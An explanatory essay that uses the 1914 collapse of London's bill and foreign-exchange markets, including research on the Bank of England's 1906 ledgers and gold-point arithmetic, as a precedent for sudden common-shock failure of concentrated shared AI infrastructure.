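# The 1914 collapse of foreign exchange markets as a precedent for sudden failure of shared AI infrastructure

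## How payments crossed borders before 1914 and what AI deployments share today

Before the First World War, merchants in much of the world settled their foreign debts through London. They used bills of exchange, which were written orders to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date, usually about three months ahead. The holder of a bill could sell it for cash before it fell due. Sterling bills financed about half of world trade, according to *The Origination and Distribution of Money Market Instruments* (Accominotti, Lucena-Piquero and Ugolini, 2020), and banks abroad kept them among their reserves.

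This market stopped in the last week of July 1914. Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July. *The Great War and the Bank of England as Market Maker*, by Anson, Bholat and colleagues, recounts that some banks began pulling their money out of the London market on Monday 27 July, and that by Thursday nobody could trade a bill. The London Stock Exchange closed on Friday. On Sunday 2 August, before Britain had entered the war, the British government declared a moratorium on bills, which legally postponed the date when they had to be paid.

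London's international payments network worked every day and had many members, but in 1914 it stopped within days. Its members had looked easy to replace, a belief historians have since been able to test using the Bank of England's ledgers for 1906. A similar failure may now be possible in artificial intelligence, because many separate businesses run on models, clouds and data centres supplied by a small number of companies. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) applies the financial idea of systemic risk to AI, drawing on the bank runs of the 1930s and the crisis of 2008. Nobody seems to have published the same exercise for 1914, so a comparison has to combine research on financial history with research on AI as infrastructure, starting with how each system works on an ordinary day.

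### One bill, from Moscow to London

A bill for £3,000 in the archive of Kleinwort & Co., transcribed by Accominotti and colleagues, passed through nearly every kind of firm in the chain. Kleinworts was an acceptance house, a London firm that charged a fee to guarantee payment of bills for clients, often abroad. On 10 August 1910 the Société L. Bauer & Co. of Moscow drew the bill on Kleinworts, payable after three months, and immediately sold it to the Azow-Don Commerzbank, probably its own bank. The same day the Azow-Don bank sold the bill to the Union Discount Company of London and sent it to England. Union Discount was a discount house, which bought bills below face value with money borrowed from banks at very short notice. Kleinworts signed, or "accepted", the bill on 15 August and passed it to Union Discount, which held it for the full three months. Kleinworts then paid the £3,000 through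 the London County & Westminster Bank, one of the joint-stock banks, the large British deposit banks. Union Discount returned the bill, and the debt was settled.

Bauer may have been exporting Russian goods, though the bill lists no shipment. In the usual export transaction, the buyer received the goods and then sent the money to the acceptance house shortly before the bill was due. Bankers used the term "remittance" for sending money abroad to settle a debt. An acceptance house depended completely on remittance because it lent only its name, while a discount house supplied the cash. At an interest rate of 4 per cent a year, a discount house would pay roughly £2,970 for a three-month bill of £3,000 and earn the other £30 by holding the bill until it was due.

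The exporter in such a chain risked the least, since it was paid within days and only its signature remained on the bill. Its local bank was more exposed, because anyone who sold a bill also endorsed it, and an endorser had to pay if the acceptance house did not.

Kleinworts owed £3,000 whatever happened in Moscow. To protect itself, it collected reports from correspondents abroad on each merchant's capital, trade and personal character, and kept them in "client information books". One report describes the owners of a leather and fur business near Hamburg as competent and respectable. City custom reportedly also held that a house should not guarantee bills for more than three or four times its capital and reserves. A house at the upper limit would lose all its capital and reserves if a quarter of what it had guaranteed never arrived from abroad. The custom makes sense when merchants go bankrupt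 one at a time, but it offers little protection against a common shock, a single event that hits many members of a network at once.

A discount house tied up its money in bills for weeks or months, but it had borrowed much of that money "at call" from banks that could ask for it back almost immediately. On most days this hardly mattered, because the house could resell the bills or borrow from another bank.

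Finally, the joint-stock banks were lending their depositors' money. In *War and Lombard Street* (1915), the financial journalist Hartley Withers printed a slightly simplified version of a real bank's balance sheet. The bank owed its depositors £85.25 million, payable on demand or at a few days' notice. It held £14 million in cash, £12 million in loans at call and short notice (some of it lent to the Stock Exchange) and £16 million in bills. The bank could expect to draw on this £42 million first, but two-thirds of it depended on somebody else being able to repay a loan or buy a bill. If a banker called in loans from the discount houses to be safer, the discount houses would have to sell bills to the same banks that were calling in loans.

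The Bank of England bought eligible bills for cash even in bad times. *International Trade Finance from the Origins to the Present* (Accominotti and Ugolini, 2018) credits that policy with much of the bill's standing as a safe asset. Investors in Buenos Aires or Berlin could hold a bill drawn by a firm they had never heard of, because a London house had guaranteed it and the Bank would probably buy it.

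A bill's buyer could also read on it the names of the firms that had guaranteed it, but not who had lent the discount house its money or whether a client in Moscow would be able to obtain sterling in November.

### Finding sterling, and the gold points

Debtors abroad normally paid London by buying a claim on London from a bank at home, rather than by sending coins. The bank had such claims to sell because other customers had exported goods, sold securities or borrowed there. *The International Gold Standard Reinterpreted, 1914-1934* (Brown, 1940) describes the foreign balances in London as a revolving fund of working capital. Most of the money was already pledged to coming payments, and new London credit kept refilling the fund. This dependence on new credit was the least obvious feature of the system and probably the most important. Withers put the debtors' side as "But how can I pay you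 if you don't lend me the wherewithal?" If acceptance houses stopped guaranteeing new bills, they also cut off part of the sterling that foreigners would have used to pay the old ones.

There was one other way to pay, which was to ship gold. Under the gold standard a country fixed its currency to a weight of gold, exchanged the two freely at that rate and let anyone export or import the metal. A pound represented 4.8665 times as much gold as a dollar, so the par rate was $4.8665 to the pound. The market rate could drift away from par, but only as far as the gold points, the exchange rates beyond which shipping gold was cheaper than buying foreign currency. For a New Yorker with a debt in London the limit was

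upper gold point = par × (1 + c)

where c is the cost of shipping, insurance and interest, with some minor handling charges, as a fraction of the sum sent. The lower point, at which it paid to bring gold from London to New York, was par × (1 − c′), with c′ the cost of the journey in that direction.

*Gold exports and imports*, a chapter from an American banking manual of the period, itemises one actual shipment of gold bars to London:

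| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Gold from the US Treasury | $250,000 |
| Freight, 5/32 of 1 per cent | $390 |
| Insurance, 1/20 of 1 per cent | $125 |
| Assay office charge | $100 |
| Interest, three days at 4 per cent | $83 |
| Cartage and packing | $20 |
| Total | $250,718 |

The gold fetched £51,380 in London. Dividing the dollar figure by this amount gives $4.88 to the pound, about 0.27 per cent above par. When sterling cost more than that, the banker made a profit by shipping gold and selling claims on the London proceeds.

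Officer, in *Gold Standard*, puts the cost higher, at an average of 0.5025 per cent for 1911 to 1914, which implies a price of about $4.89 per pound. The two figures are compatible because Officer includes a normal profit and a risk premium in the costs, whereas the banker in the manual shipped his bars for the publicity and exactly broke even. On Officer's estimates, the dollar price of a pound could move between about $4.84 and $4.89 before gold began to cross the Atlantic.

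No official enforced these limits. If sterling rose to $4.92 in New York, a banker could ship gold to London, create a balance there for $4.88 or $4.89 a pound, and sell it for $4.92. The extra sterling on offer would bring the price back down. Officer says this required a profit to be made and confidence that both governments would keep the gold price fixed and leave trade in gold and currency free. It also required firms willing to do the work. According to the manual, half a dozen firms and banks handled practically all the gold shipments from New York, usually for a profit of $400 to $1,000 on each million dollars, and some of the strongest houses in the city refused to do it. The entire exchange market thus relied on a side business of a few firms as its fallback, and Brown judges that gold could not have replaced any large part of the normal remittance business.

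Marine insurance added only $125 to the cost of shipping $250,000 in gold, but bankers would not ship bullion without it. Without insurance, c was therefore undefined and the exchange rate had no upper limit. In the first days of the war, nobody could insure gold against the new risks at sea, so the gold points no longer limited the exchange rate.

The telegraph, by contrast, mattered because it was fast. Dealers in New York and London could compare prices by cable within the same hour, and a bank could cable its London correspondent to pay someone that day. Bills and gold still travelled by train and steamship. The Moscow bill took five days to get Kleinworts' signature, and the manual allows ten days' interest for gold shipped from London to New York. A creditor's demand could therefore reach a debtor in minutes, even if the debtor needed a week or more to send the money.

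### One request from an AI agent

An ordinary AI transaction is harder to picture because it takes seconds and leaves no paper. Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to reorder stock. An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks and deal with other systems with little human direction. It runs inside an application, which holds its instructions, the price lists and the password for the ordering system. When the agent has to decide something, the application sends the relevant text to a model that usually runs on someone else's computers.

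A request to an AI model first relies on internet services. One turns the provider's name into a numerical address, and another often filters out attacks before they reach the provider. The request then reaches the model provider, a company that sells access to AI models it runs on its own or rented computers. The provider checks the customer's key and usage limit and sends the request to an available machine. Very often that machine belongs to a cloud company, which may also supply the provider's storage and login systems. The machine is in a data centre, where racks of specialised chips do the arithmetic and need constant electricity and cooling.

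The answer comes back up the same route. The agent reads it, looks something up in a supplier's system (which may have its own agent) and sends another request. One stock order can take dozens of these round trips, and each requires every layer to be working.

Shared AI infrastructure consists of the chips, data centres, clouds, network services and hosted models that many separate applications depend on. Fewer firms supply the lower layers. Thousands of companies write applications, but only a handful sell access to the most capable models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google account for more than half of the world's spending on rented cloud infrastructure. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the open market, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

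Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, makes the same point about British finance, that a few firms supply the leading models and the infrastructure under those firms is even more concentrated. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority had found by November 2024 that about three quarters of British financial firms were using AI. General-purpose models, which a bank would normally get from an outside supplier, accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses. Those figures are two years old and measure adoption, so they don't show how many firms would stop operating if one supplier stopped. But in April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee named concentration among outside suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk.

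Shelby adds that an individual firm cannot see this shared dependency. The old system was more transparent in this respect, because the holder of a bill could at least read the guarantors' names. A wholesaler with two AI suppliers may not know that both rent machines in the same data centre. Such a customer depends on substitutability, meaning how easily the users of a failed intermediary can switch to another, and counting suppliers at the top of the stack is a poor way to measure it. Several AI services have gone down together in 2025 and 2026.

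AI deployments can also depend on the same model or on similar ones. Hacker and colleagues distinguish hundreds of applications built on one model, which all inherit its faults, from different models that fail together because their makers trained them on similar data or built them in similar ways. Researchers call errors correlated when different models make mistakes on the same occasions, so that using several gives less protection than their number suggests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar warning about finance and supply chains, but grants that more automation need not make an economy less stable if firms keep diverse systems and working fallbacks.

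A model can also go wrong while it is still running. Shelby gives the example of a lending model whose applicants slowly change. The model still scores every application on time and passes every availability check, but its decisions get steadily worse. By contrast, everyone concerned with a London bill knew on its due date whether it had been paid.

### Tight coupling

Both chains are long, but a sudden stop also depends on how much slack there is between links. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which several small failures, each manageable alone, combined to melt much of the reactor core. In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), he used "tight coupling" to mean that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", as quoted in *When Accidents Are Normal*. When parts are tightly coupled, trouble in one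 reaches the others before anyone can step in.

Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, describes a tightly coupled system as one in which the work cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method will reach the goal. Such a system has little spare equipment or staff, and substitutes exist only where a designer provided them in advance. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. Perrow's example is a university, which can replace an absent teacher and change the order of its courses. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate the damage once part of it gives way.

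By these tests the bill market was loose in some places and tight in others. It was loose between exporter and importer, because the importer had three months to pay and the bill had many possible buyers in the meantime. It was tight between the banks and the discount houses, because a call loan could end at almost no notice. The due date was also tight, because an acceptance house had to pay that day or default, and only a change in the law could give it longer. The slack visible in the goods trade depended entirely on loans that had no slack.

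An AI request has less slack at every step. The application waits seconds or minutes, tries again, and then gives up. Switching to another provider works only if the developers have written and tested the switch in advance, which makes it a designed-in substitute in Perrow's sense. The wholesaler's best buffer may be an unplanned one, the clerk who did the ordering before the agent came and still remembers how, but this buffer gets weaker every year the agent works well.

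Perrow's full theory fits 1914 less well than the term does. In his sense, a "normal accident" requires tight coupling and also complexity, which lets small faults inside the system combine in ways that no designer foresaw. He lists global financial markets and software failures among the newer candidates. But the trouble in July 1914 came from outside, and Withers insisted that no weakness in English banking had caused it and that no credit system could have withstood such a shock. Withers was hardly neutral, since his preface admits that he wrote the book to make the strength of British finance better known. Still, the outside shock is well documented, and coupling explains only how quickly it spread. Perrow also notes that air traffic control became more loosely coupled once controllers could keep aircraft further apart on separate routes, which suggests that the slack in a network is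 at least partly a choice.

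## How robust the London money market looked before the war

Research on the Bank of England's ledgers largely confirms that the firms in the London money market were as easy to replace as they looked, at least when they failed one at a time. Every bill the Bank bought carried the names of the firms that had handled it. Accominotti, Lucena and Ugolini (2022), in *Intermediaries’ Substitutability and Financial Network Resilience*, used the names from 1906 to rebuild the network, then removed firms from it to see who would lose access. They found no firm whose failure could have done great damage, but in 1914 the same market stopped within a week.

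### Removing one firm at a time

The ledgers list 23,493 bills that the Bank rediscounted in 1906, meaning it bought them from a firm that had already bought them once. The bills involved 4,970 participants, of whom 1,680 were in London and the other 3,290 were borrowers elsewhere, from Calcutta and Buenos Aires to Paris, Texas. Accominotti and colleagues treated each bill as a chain linking the borrower that drew it, the London guarantor that accepted it and the lender that discounted it. Many bills repeated the same chain, so there were 8,888 different chains.

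Keeping each chain whole, rather than splitting it into pairs, affects the result. Suppose a merchant in Riga has always borrowed through the same guarantor and the same lender, and the lender fails. The guarantor also does business with other lenders, so a map of pairs would show that the merchant had another way to borrow. But the ledgers show no other lender taking this merchant's bills, so the authors counted the merchant as cut off.

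They repeated the exercise for all 1,535 firms that acted as guarantor or lender, and calculated for each firm

share losing access = participants found only in that firm's chains ÷ all other participants

Losing Union Discount, the house that bought the Moscow bill in 1910, would have cut off the most participants, about 389 or 7.83 per cent. The Anglo-Foreign Banking Corporation, which provided guarantees and loans for overseas clients, came next with 5.41 per cent. No other firm exceeded 4 per cent, and 597 could have disappeared without cutting off anyone.

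To judge whether 7.83 per cent is low, the authors simulated 250 scale-free networks of the same size. In a scale-free network, participants prefer partners that already have many partners, so a few hubs get most of the business. Modern interbank markets tend to have this structure. In the median simulation, losing the most important firm cut off 29 per cent of participants, and even in the mildest one it cut off 9.3 per cent.

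About 62 per cent of borrowers appear in only one chain, so as far as the ledgers show, each of them depended completely on one guarantor and one lender. But they did not all depend on the same ones. In Casablanca, Tangier and two other Moroccan ports, most borrowers relied on C. Murdoch & Co., a merchant bank that specialised in African customers. Its failure would have been a disaster in Casablanca, but hardly anyone in London would have noticed.

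Guarantors were also harder to replace than lenders. In 40 per cent of the 360 cities with at least two bills, no borrower had more than one guarantor, while in 32 per cent no borrower had more than one lender. Yet lending was far more concentrated, with the twenty largest lenders holding 85 per cent of the market and the twenty largest guarantors less than 38 per cent. Guarantors were probably harder to replace because they had to know the borrower, whereas a lender could rely on the guarantor's signature. A firm's market share is therefore a poor measure of how hard it would be to replace.

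All these figures are calculated on the assumption that no new relationships form, so a borrower that loses its guarantor never finds another. Real merchants would have looked for one. The calculation therefore exaggerates the damage from lost connections, and the authors call their results an upper bound.

The sample is also small, because the Bank bought only a small minority of the sterling bills issued. Accominotti and colleagues had concluded from cross-checks, however, that its purchases were fairly representative of the whole market. They also tested the effect of missing bills by drawing random subsets of 1,000 to 8,000 chains. The score of the most important firm fell as the subsets grew, which suggests that a fuller record would make the market look even more robust. But this test treats the ledgers as a random sample, and the Bank had rules about which bills it would buy.

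The calculation has two limitations that are more serious for any comparison with 1914. It counts participants but leaves out the sums involved, and it assumes that a firm's partners lose only a connection when it fails. A lender holding £100,000 of bills guaranteed by a bankrupt house might soon have been bankrupt too. The upper bound applies only to lost connections, and nobody has calculated one for financial losses that spread.

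### Removing many firms together

The market looks weaker when Accominotti and colleagues remove several firms. Removing the ten most important destroys about half of the chains. Removing fifty, roughly 3 per cent of all guarantors and lenders, destroys 93 per cent. These losses are very large, though a scale-free network does much worse, with nothing left after seven removals.

The authors also removed whole groups of firms at once:

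| Group removed | Firms | Participants sharing a chain with the group | Participants losing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount houses | 20 | 65.7% | 42.1% |
| British banks with overseas branches | 45 | 40.6% | 21.2% |
| Largest acceptance houses | 10 | 22.3% | 11.5% |
| Largest joint-stock banks | 11 | 11.6% | 5.7% |

No group was important enough to close the market on its own. But the figure for the joint-stock banks is almost certainly too low as a guide to a crisis, because it counts them only where they acted as guarantor or lender on a bill. They also lent the discount houses much of their money, and no bill recorded those loans. If the banks called in the loans, the twenty discount houses would be in trouble too, and more than seven times as many participants depended on those houses.

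The crisis of July 1914 went beyond any of these groups, because the approach of war threatened the remittances that guarantors in general relied on. Every chain in the 1906 data runs through a guarantor, so every chain breaks if all guarantors come under suspicion together. This could happen without any guarantor going bankrupt, since a lender who could not tell which signatures were still good had reason to refuse them all. Looking for another guarantor, which the simulations rule out by assumption, would not have helped much.

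Some simple arithmetic shows how much the difference between separate and shared failures matters. Suppose a business can use any of three suppliers, and each is out of action 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three are out together 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, which is one time in a million, or about half a minute a year. Now add a common shock, also present 1 per cent of the time, that stops every supplier. The general formula is

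probability that all fail = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

where c is the probability of the common shock, p is the probability that a supplier fails for its own reasons, and n is the number of suppliers. For three suppliers this gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about one in a hundred. The half-minute has become more than three and a half days a year.

| Suppliers | All fail, independent causes only | All fail, with a 1% common shock |
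|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.99% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.01% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1.0001% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0000% |

A second supplier is worth having in both columns. Suppliers beyond the second give almost no protection against the common shock, and only a lower c will help.

The shock also raises each supplier's failure rate to almost 2 per cent, but a shared cause matters even without that increase. If each supplier still failed 1 per cent of the time, and only a tenth of those failures came from a shared cause, all three would fail together about one time in a thousand, a thousand times as often as if they failed independently.

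These percentages are invented for illustration. Nobody knows the value of c for the London market in 1906, or for a company today whose AI suppliers may rent space in the same data centre or sell models with similar faults. A good record is weak evidence about it. If a common shock has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, independently of other years, the chance of eight quiet years in a row is 0.99⁸, or 92 per cent. The calm years after 1906 were therefore almost as likely with this danger as without it.

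### Close markets and calm prices

Market prices might have given a better warning, since investors had money at stake and followed politics closely. These markets were also working extremely well by the usual measures. In *The Remarkable Efficiency of the Dollar-Sterling Gold Standard, 1890–1906*, Officer compared the harm that exchange-rate movements did with the harm they would have done if traders had exploited the gold points perfectly. He rated the market only marginally less efficient than the exchange market in a period beginning in 1950. In a later book, he found that traders exploited the gold points much more efficiently than differences in interest rates between the two countries.

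His estimates build the gold points up from the costs of shipping. Canjels, Prakash-Canjels and Taylor (2004), in *Measuring Market Integration*, instead inferred them from daily exchange rates for 1879 to 1913. In their model, the rate moves freely inside a band and is pulled back once it leaves, so they could estimate how wide the band was and how fast traders corrected a violation. Both methods measure integration when ships sailed and insurers covered the gold on board, so we can infer little from even an excellent result about what happens to the band when insurance disappears.

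Exchange rates stayed steady until shortly before the collapse. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008) gives weekly forward rates for sterling in Paris, St Petersburg, Vienna, Berlin and New York. Between 5 June and 24 July 1914, none of the five varied by much more than 1 per cent. For 31 July, the paper gives a rate only for Paris.

Government bonds tell nearly the same story. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, so frightened investors should push yields up. Ferguson's figures, in per cent a year, come from *The Economist*:

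| 1914 | Britain | France | Russia | Austria | Germany | First-class commercial bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 3.33 | 3.59 | 4.13 | 4.71 | 3.90 | 2.38 |
| 10 July | 3.30 | 3.62 | 4.13 | 4.65 | 3.92 | 2.00 |
| 17 July | 3.29 | 3.62 | 4.13 | 4.94 | 3.92 | 2.13 |
| 24 July | 3.33 | 3.69 | 4.13 | 5.00 | 3.95 | 2.56 |
| 31 July | 3.55 | 3.64 | 4.24 | 5.13 | 4.11 | 5.00 |

An assassin killed the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June. Three weeks later, the British yield and the interest rate on bills were both lower than before the murder, and the Russian yield had not changed. Only the Austrian yield had clearly risen. Investors seem to have expected trouble for Austria, perhaps a local war with Serbia, but for hardly any other country. The earliest English-language report Ferguson could find that the crisis might hurt markets appeared on page 19 of *The Times* on 22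 July. The French yield fell in the final week, probably because printed prices were no longer very informative, since the fall is hard to explain as confidence in France.

In the decade before the war, crises over Morocco and the Balkans barely disturbed London bond prices. By 1913, Greece and Nicaragua were the only foreign or colonial borrowers in London whose bonds yielded more than two percentage points above Britain's.

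Yet people had long known what a great war would do to financial markets. In *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, Ferguson (2005) quotes an 1885 article in *The Economist* that predicted continental central banks would prepare for war by selling their English bills in London and withdrawing gold. In 1899 the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch expected the outbreak of war to cut the price of securities by 25 to 50 per cent. But Ferguson argues that investors had no basis for attaching a probability to such a war, and that years of easy money had made them complacent. He cites Keynes, who in 1937 used the prospect of a European war as an example of something about which "We simply do not know."

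Other economists doubt that calm prices can show so much. Richard Cooper, in the discussion printed with Ferguson's paper, argued that the chance of a crisis leading to a major war is very small, in which case markets may price it correctly. A rough calculation supports him. If investors gave war a 2 per cent chance and expected to lose 25 per cent if it came, which was Bloch's lower figure, their expected loss was half of 1 per cent. That would lift the British yield from 3.33 to about 3.35 per cent, and the same yield moved about three times that far in one uneventful week of June. Prices like these therefore cannot show whether investors thought war impossible or merely unlikely.

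Hélène Rey objected that Ferguson had only four episodes, and that prices are at best a very noisy predictor of war because they reflect so many other things. She wanted a count of false alarms as well as missed wars. William Nordhaus saw a selection bias in studying only the conflicts that turned out to be major. In *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices*, Schularick looked for rational reasons why risky governments could borrow so cheaply before the war. Improvements in the borrowers' economies explained much of this, but left an important part unexplained. He considered whether better protection for creditors could account for the rest, then settled on over-confidence.

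Writing about the calm markets of the 2000s, Barry Eichengreen suggested that lenders may give less weight to the risk of a disaster the longer ago the last one happened, and that competition can force cautious lenders to follow the others or lose business. This explanation could also fit 1914, when Europe had not had a war on the Napoleonic scale for almost a century.

The critics are more convincing about prices, but Ferguson has other evidence that investors were unprepared. He detected no move into commodities as a hedge before the war, and little sign that London investors had shifted money into American shares. Bankers had argued about whether the country held enough gold for an emergency, and he calls those debates almost the only evidence that the financial world had thought about the danger.

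## How foreign exchange dealing stopped in late July 1914

In the late spring of 1914, some bankers were preparing for trouble, though most investors were not. British banks quietly called in foreign assets while bond yields still looked calm, and lenders in Paris withdrew credits from Germany, Russia and the United States. Brown records that sterling rose above the gold export point in New York in May and June, and that large amounts of gold went to London.

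In 1890 and 1907, London lenders had also called money home and exchange rates had turned in their favour, but trade credit had kept flowing. The 1914 crisis began the same way, so bankers had little reason to expect trade credit to stop.

### From the ultimatum to 1 August

Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum on the evening of Thursday 23 July. According to *British Finance During and After the War 1914-21* (Gibson, 1921), exchange rates hardly reacted because dealers expected any war to stay local. The newspapers printed the ultimatum on Friday. At first the City thought the news little worse than the likely failure of talks about Ireland, according to an internal history the Bank of England compiled after the war. By Saturday there was panic on the Vienna stock exchange, and large selling orders were reaching London from the continent. Wall Street was still buying and took some of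 the American railway shares that Europeans wanted to sell.

On Monday 27 July some banks began calling in their short loans to discount houses and Stock Exchange firms, and the acceptance houses refused to guarantee new bills. A war would stop most remittances from clients in Germany and Austria, and the acceptance houses would then have to pay those clients' bills themselves.

The market for existing bills lasted slightly longer. Discount houses did nearly normal business on Monday, but on Tuesday they bought very little, at higher rates, and on Wednesday dealing almost stopped. The Bank's history mentions a few later deals at 10 or even 15 per cent, for bills that had sold at about 2.5 per cent the week before. Anson and colleagues date the complete standstill to Thursday 30 July, which is consistent with a few such late sales.

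Discount houses that had to repay the banks could still sell bills to the Bank of England or borrow from it. The Bank's total discounts and advances rose from £12.95 million on Saturday 25 July to £26.4 million on Wednesday and just over £40 million on Friday. This kept the discount houses in business, but the pounds went to London banks, while the people who most needed pounds were abroad.

Meanwhile the world's stock exchanges were closing one after another. According to a London Review of Books review of Richard Roberts's *Saving the City*, Vienna and Budapest decided to close on Sunday, and Brussels and the unofficial market in Paris followed on Monday. The exchanges of Spain and Portugal closed on Tuesday, and those of Amsterdam, Berlin, St Petersburg, Montreal and Rome on Wednesday. Each closure protected one city's brokers but sent its sellers to the nearest market that was open. By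 Thursday the only large exchanges still open were London, New York and the official Paris market.

Sellers from all over the world therefore crowded into the London market just as banks were withdrawing the loans that buyers would have used. Between 20 and 30 July, 387 representative securities lost an average of 5.6 per cent of their value, or £188 million in total. Shares that foreigners held in quantity fell much further, with Canadian Pacific losing 15 per cent and the mining company Rio Tinto 24 per cent.

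Falling prices also threatened the brokers' loans, which came to about £80 million, half of it from the joint-stock banks. Withers gives the example of a broker who has borrowed £100,000 against securities worth £110,000. An average fall of 5.6 per cent would have removed more than half of that £10,000 margin. If the broker had pledged only Canadian Pacific shares, their value would have fallen to £93,500, less than the loan. The bank could demand more security or repayment, and either could force the broker to sell, which lowered prices further.

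The timing made this worse, because members of the Stock Exchange settled their purchases at intervals and the settlement for a nineteen-day period fell on 27 to 29 July. Many brokers had bought for clients abroad who could no longer send the money. Seven firms failed on Wednesday and several more on Thursday. The Bank's history nevertheless calls the settlement fairly satisfactory, since few speculators had large positions open that summer.

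The London Stock Exchange closed shortly after ten on the morning of Friday 31 July, before trading began, for the first time since its foundation in 1801. New York closed the same day. Closing the London exchange stopped the fall in prices, but it also prevented banks from selling their own investments or the securities that brokers had pledged to them. Loans to discount houses were almost the only assets that banks could still turn into cash, so the banks called in more of these loans. On Saturday 1 August, the Bank of England told the government that it had lent more than £27 million in London in five days. The Bank's reserve fell from £17.4 million on Friday night to below £10 million by Saturday evening.

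### When each currency stopped trading

Foreign exchange dealing stopped over about four days. Newspapers continued to print some rates, but they were nominal quotations, meaning published prices at which nobody would actually deal. Brown gives the dates from which London's quotations for other centres became nominal:

| From | Centres |
|---|---|
| 28 July | St Petersburg |
| 29 July | Genoa, New York, Montreal |
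| 30 July | Paris, Brussels, Berlin, Vienna, Amsterdam, Zurich, Madrid, Stockholm, Lisbon, China |
| 31 July | India, Brazil, Argentina |

The Bank's history puts the end of dealing in dollars a day earlier, on 28 July. Accounts can be expected to differ, because no authority declared the market closed and dealers stopped quoting prices they would honour. Both versions place the stoppage before the London Stock Exchange closed and several days before Britain entered the war. The list also includes neutral countries on three continents, so the fighting itself cannot explain the stoppage.

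Published exchange rates could understate the damage, and by that measure Japan would have ranked among the countries least affected. The yen barely fell against sterling on paper, yet in August Japan had no export bill in London on which anyone could raise money. In New York the published rate for the yen stayed at exactly 49 through August and September, while no dealer there would quote a real price for it.

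### Why sterling ran short

Some time before the war, Withers told a society in Cambridge that Britain could enter a continental war without much financial trouble from abroad. He reasoned that other countries owed London so much that it would only have to ask for repayment and exchange rates would move in its favour. The forecast was, in his own words, "so aggressively true that it falsified itself", because rates moved so far in London's favour that nobody could buy a bill on London at all.

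Several groups needed sterling at once. Merchants needed it, as always, to pay bills falling due. London's banks and finance houses were calling back money from abroad, and their debtors had to find pounds to repay them. People on the continent bringing money home from America or Asia also went through London, the main European market for dollars, yen and South American currencies. Between 24 and 27 July sterling rose against the German, Austrian, Italian, Russian, American, Spanish and Swedish currencies, and Brown attributes most of this to the recall of London's own money.

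The supply of sterling fell at the same time. Foreigners had normally obtained part of their sterling from exports and part from new London credit. Withers gives the example of a Danish bank that drew bills on a London acceptance house, sold them and lent the proceeds to butter producers. When the bills fell due, the bank could draw and sell new ones to pay them off, and sometimes it could keep doing this for years. Once the acceptance house refused new bills, the Danes had to repay in full, within weeks, a loan they had thought of as semi-permanent.

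Suppose, using invented figures, that foreign debtors need £100 in a normal week and get £60 from exports and £40 from new credit. If London's lenders stop the new credit and also call in £30 of existing loans, the debtors need £130 and have only £60, although every one of them may be as solvent as before.

Withers puts the bills outstanding at about £350 million. If they fell due evenly over three months, debtors and guarantors had to find around £27 million a week. Not all of this money had to come from abroad, but the weekly total was about equal to all the gold coin the Bank of England held before the crisis, which was £26.5 million according to NatWest Group's *August 1914*.

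Other ways of obtaining sterling failed in the same week. Foreign governments and companies could normally borrow in London by issuing bonds, but these new issues fell from £16.2 million in July to £340,000 in August. Foreigners also raised sterling by selling enormous quantities of securities in London, until the Stock Exchange closed.

No other financial centre was in a position to lend the missing money. French bankers were bringing their own funds home, Germany was about to go to war, and New York was struggling to pay its own debts to London. The research on the 1906 ledgers had found that a borrower could usually do without any particular London firm. That did not help in the last week of July, because nobody could do without London as a whole.

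France was the main exception to the sterling shortage. Its bankers held large balances in London, so they were selling pounds when almost everyone else was trying to buy them. The price of a pound in Paris fell from about 25.17 francs to 24.50, and gold left London for France. This supports the explanation that debts moved the exchange rates, because the pound rose where people owed money to London and fell where London owed money to them. Withers used the same reasoning against a rumour that German banks had drained money from the London market just before the war. If they had, the pound should have fallen in Berlin, but it rose from 20.50 marks to more than 20.60.

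Historians disagree somewhat about what kind of crisis this was. Roberts regards 1914 as a crisis of liquidity, in which sound debtors could not get the means to pay in time. This describes an American or Brazilian merchant well but is less convincing for the acceptance houses. Anson and colleagues point out that even after the immediate shortage had passed, many bills were unlikely ever to be repaid, especially by clients in enemy countries. According to NatWest Group, just eight acceptance houses were £50 million short between them by 31 July.

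### Why gold did not hold the rate

Gold shipments should have kept the price of a pound in New York from rising much above $4.88 or $4.89. For a merchant there who owed £10,000, the gold export point worked as a ceiling on the bill:

| Price of a pound in New York | Cost of £10,000 | Extra cost over par |
|---|---|---|
| $4.8665 (par) | $48,665 | none |
| $4.88 (gold export point) | $48,800 | $135 |
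| $4.94 (28 July) | $49,400 | $735 |
| $6.35 (end of July) | $63,500 | $14,835 |

At $6.35 the merchant needed $14,700 more than at the export point, an increase of about 30 per cent. A merchant who had sold his goods at an ordinary profit would probably have lost money by paying on time.

Sources differ on how high the price went. Brown reports that sterling rose from $4.89 to $6.35 in the final week of July, with only nominal prices from the start of August. The Bank's history gives $4.94 for 28 July and calls the rate nominal after that, while Withers had heard that the pound touched $7 early in August. Gibson mentions a rise of as much as 30 per cent in a single day, which matches Brown's increase for the whole week and may refer to the same jump. Probably a few desperate buyers faced prices like these and very little sterling changed hands. The $6.35 figure is good evidence that the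 ceiling had gone, but it is a poor guide to what most debtors paid, since most could not buy sterling at all.

Gold did move at first, and by 28 July bankers in New York had booked $15 million of it for London. In the week ending 1 August, nearly $15 million left for England and almost $10 million for France. But the exchange rate was already above the gold export point on 28 July, so these shipments were too small or too slow to hold it at that point.

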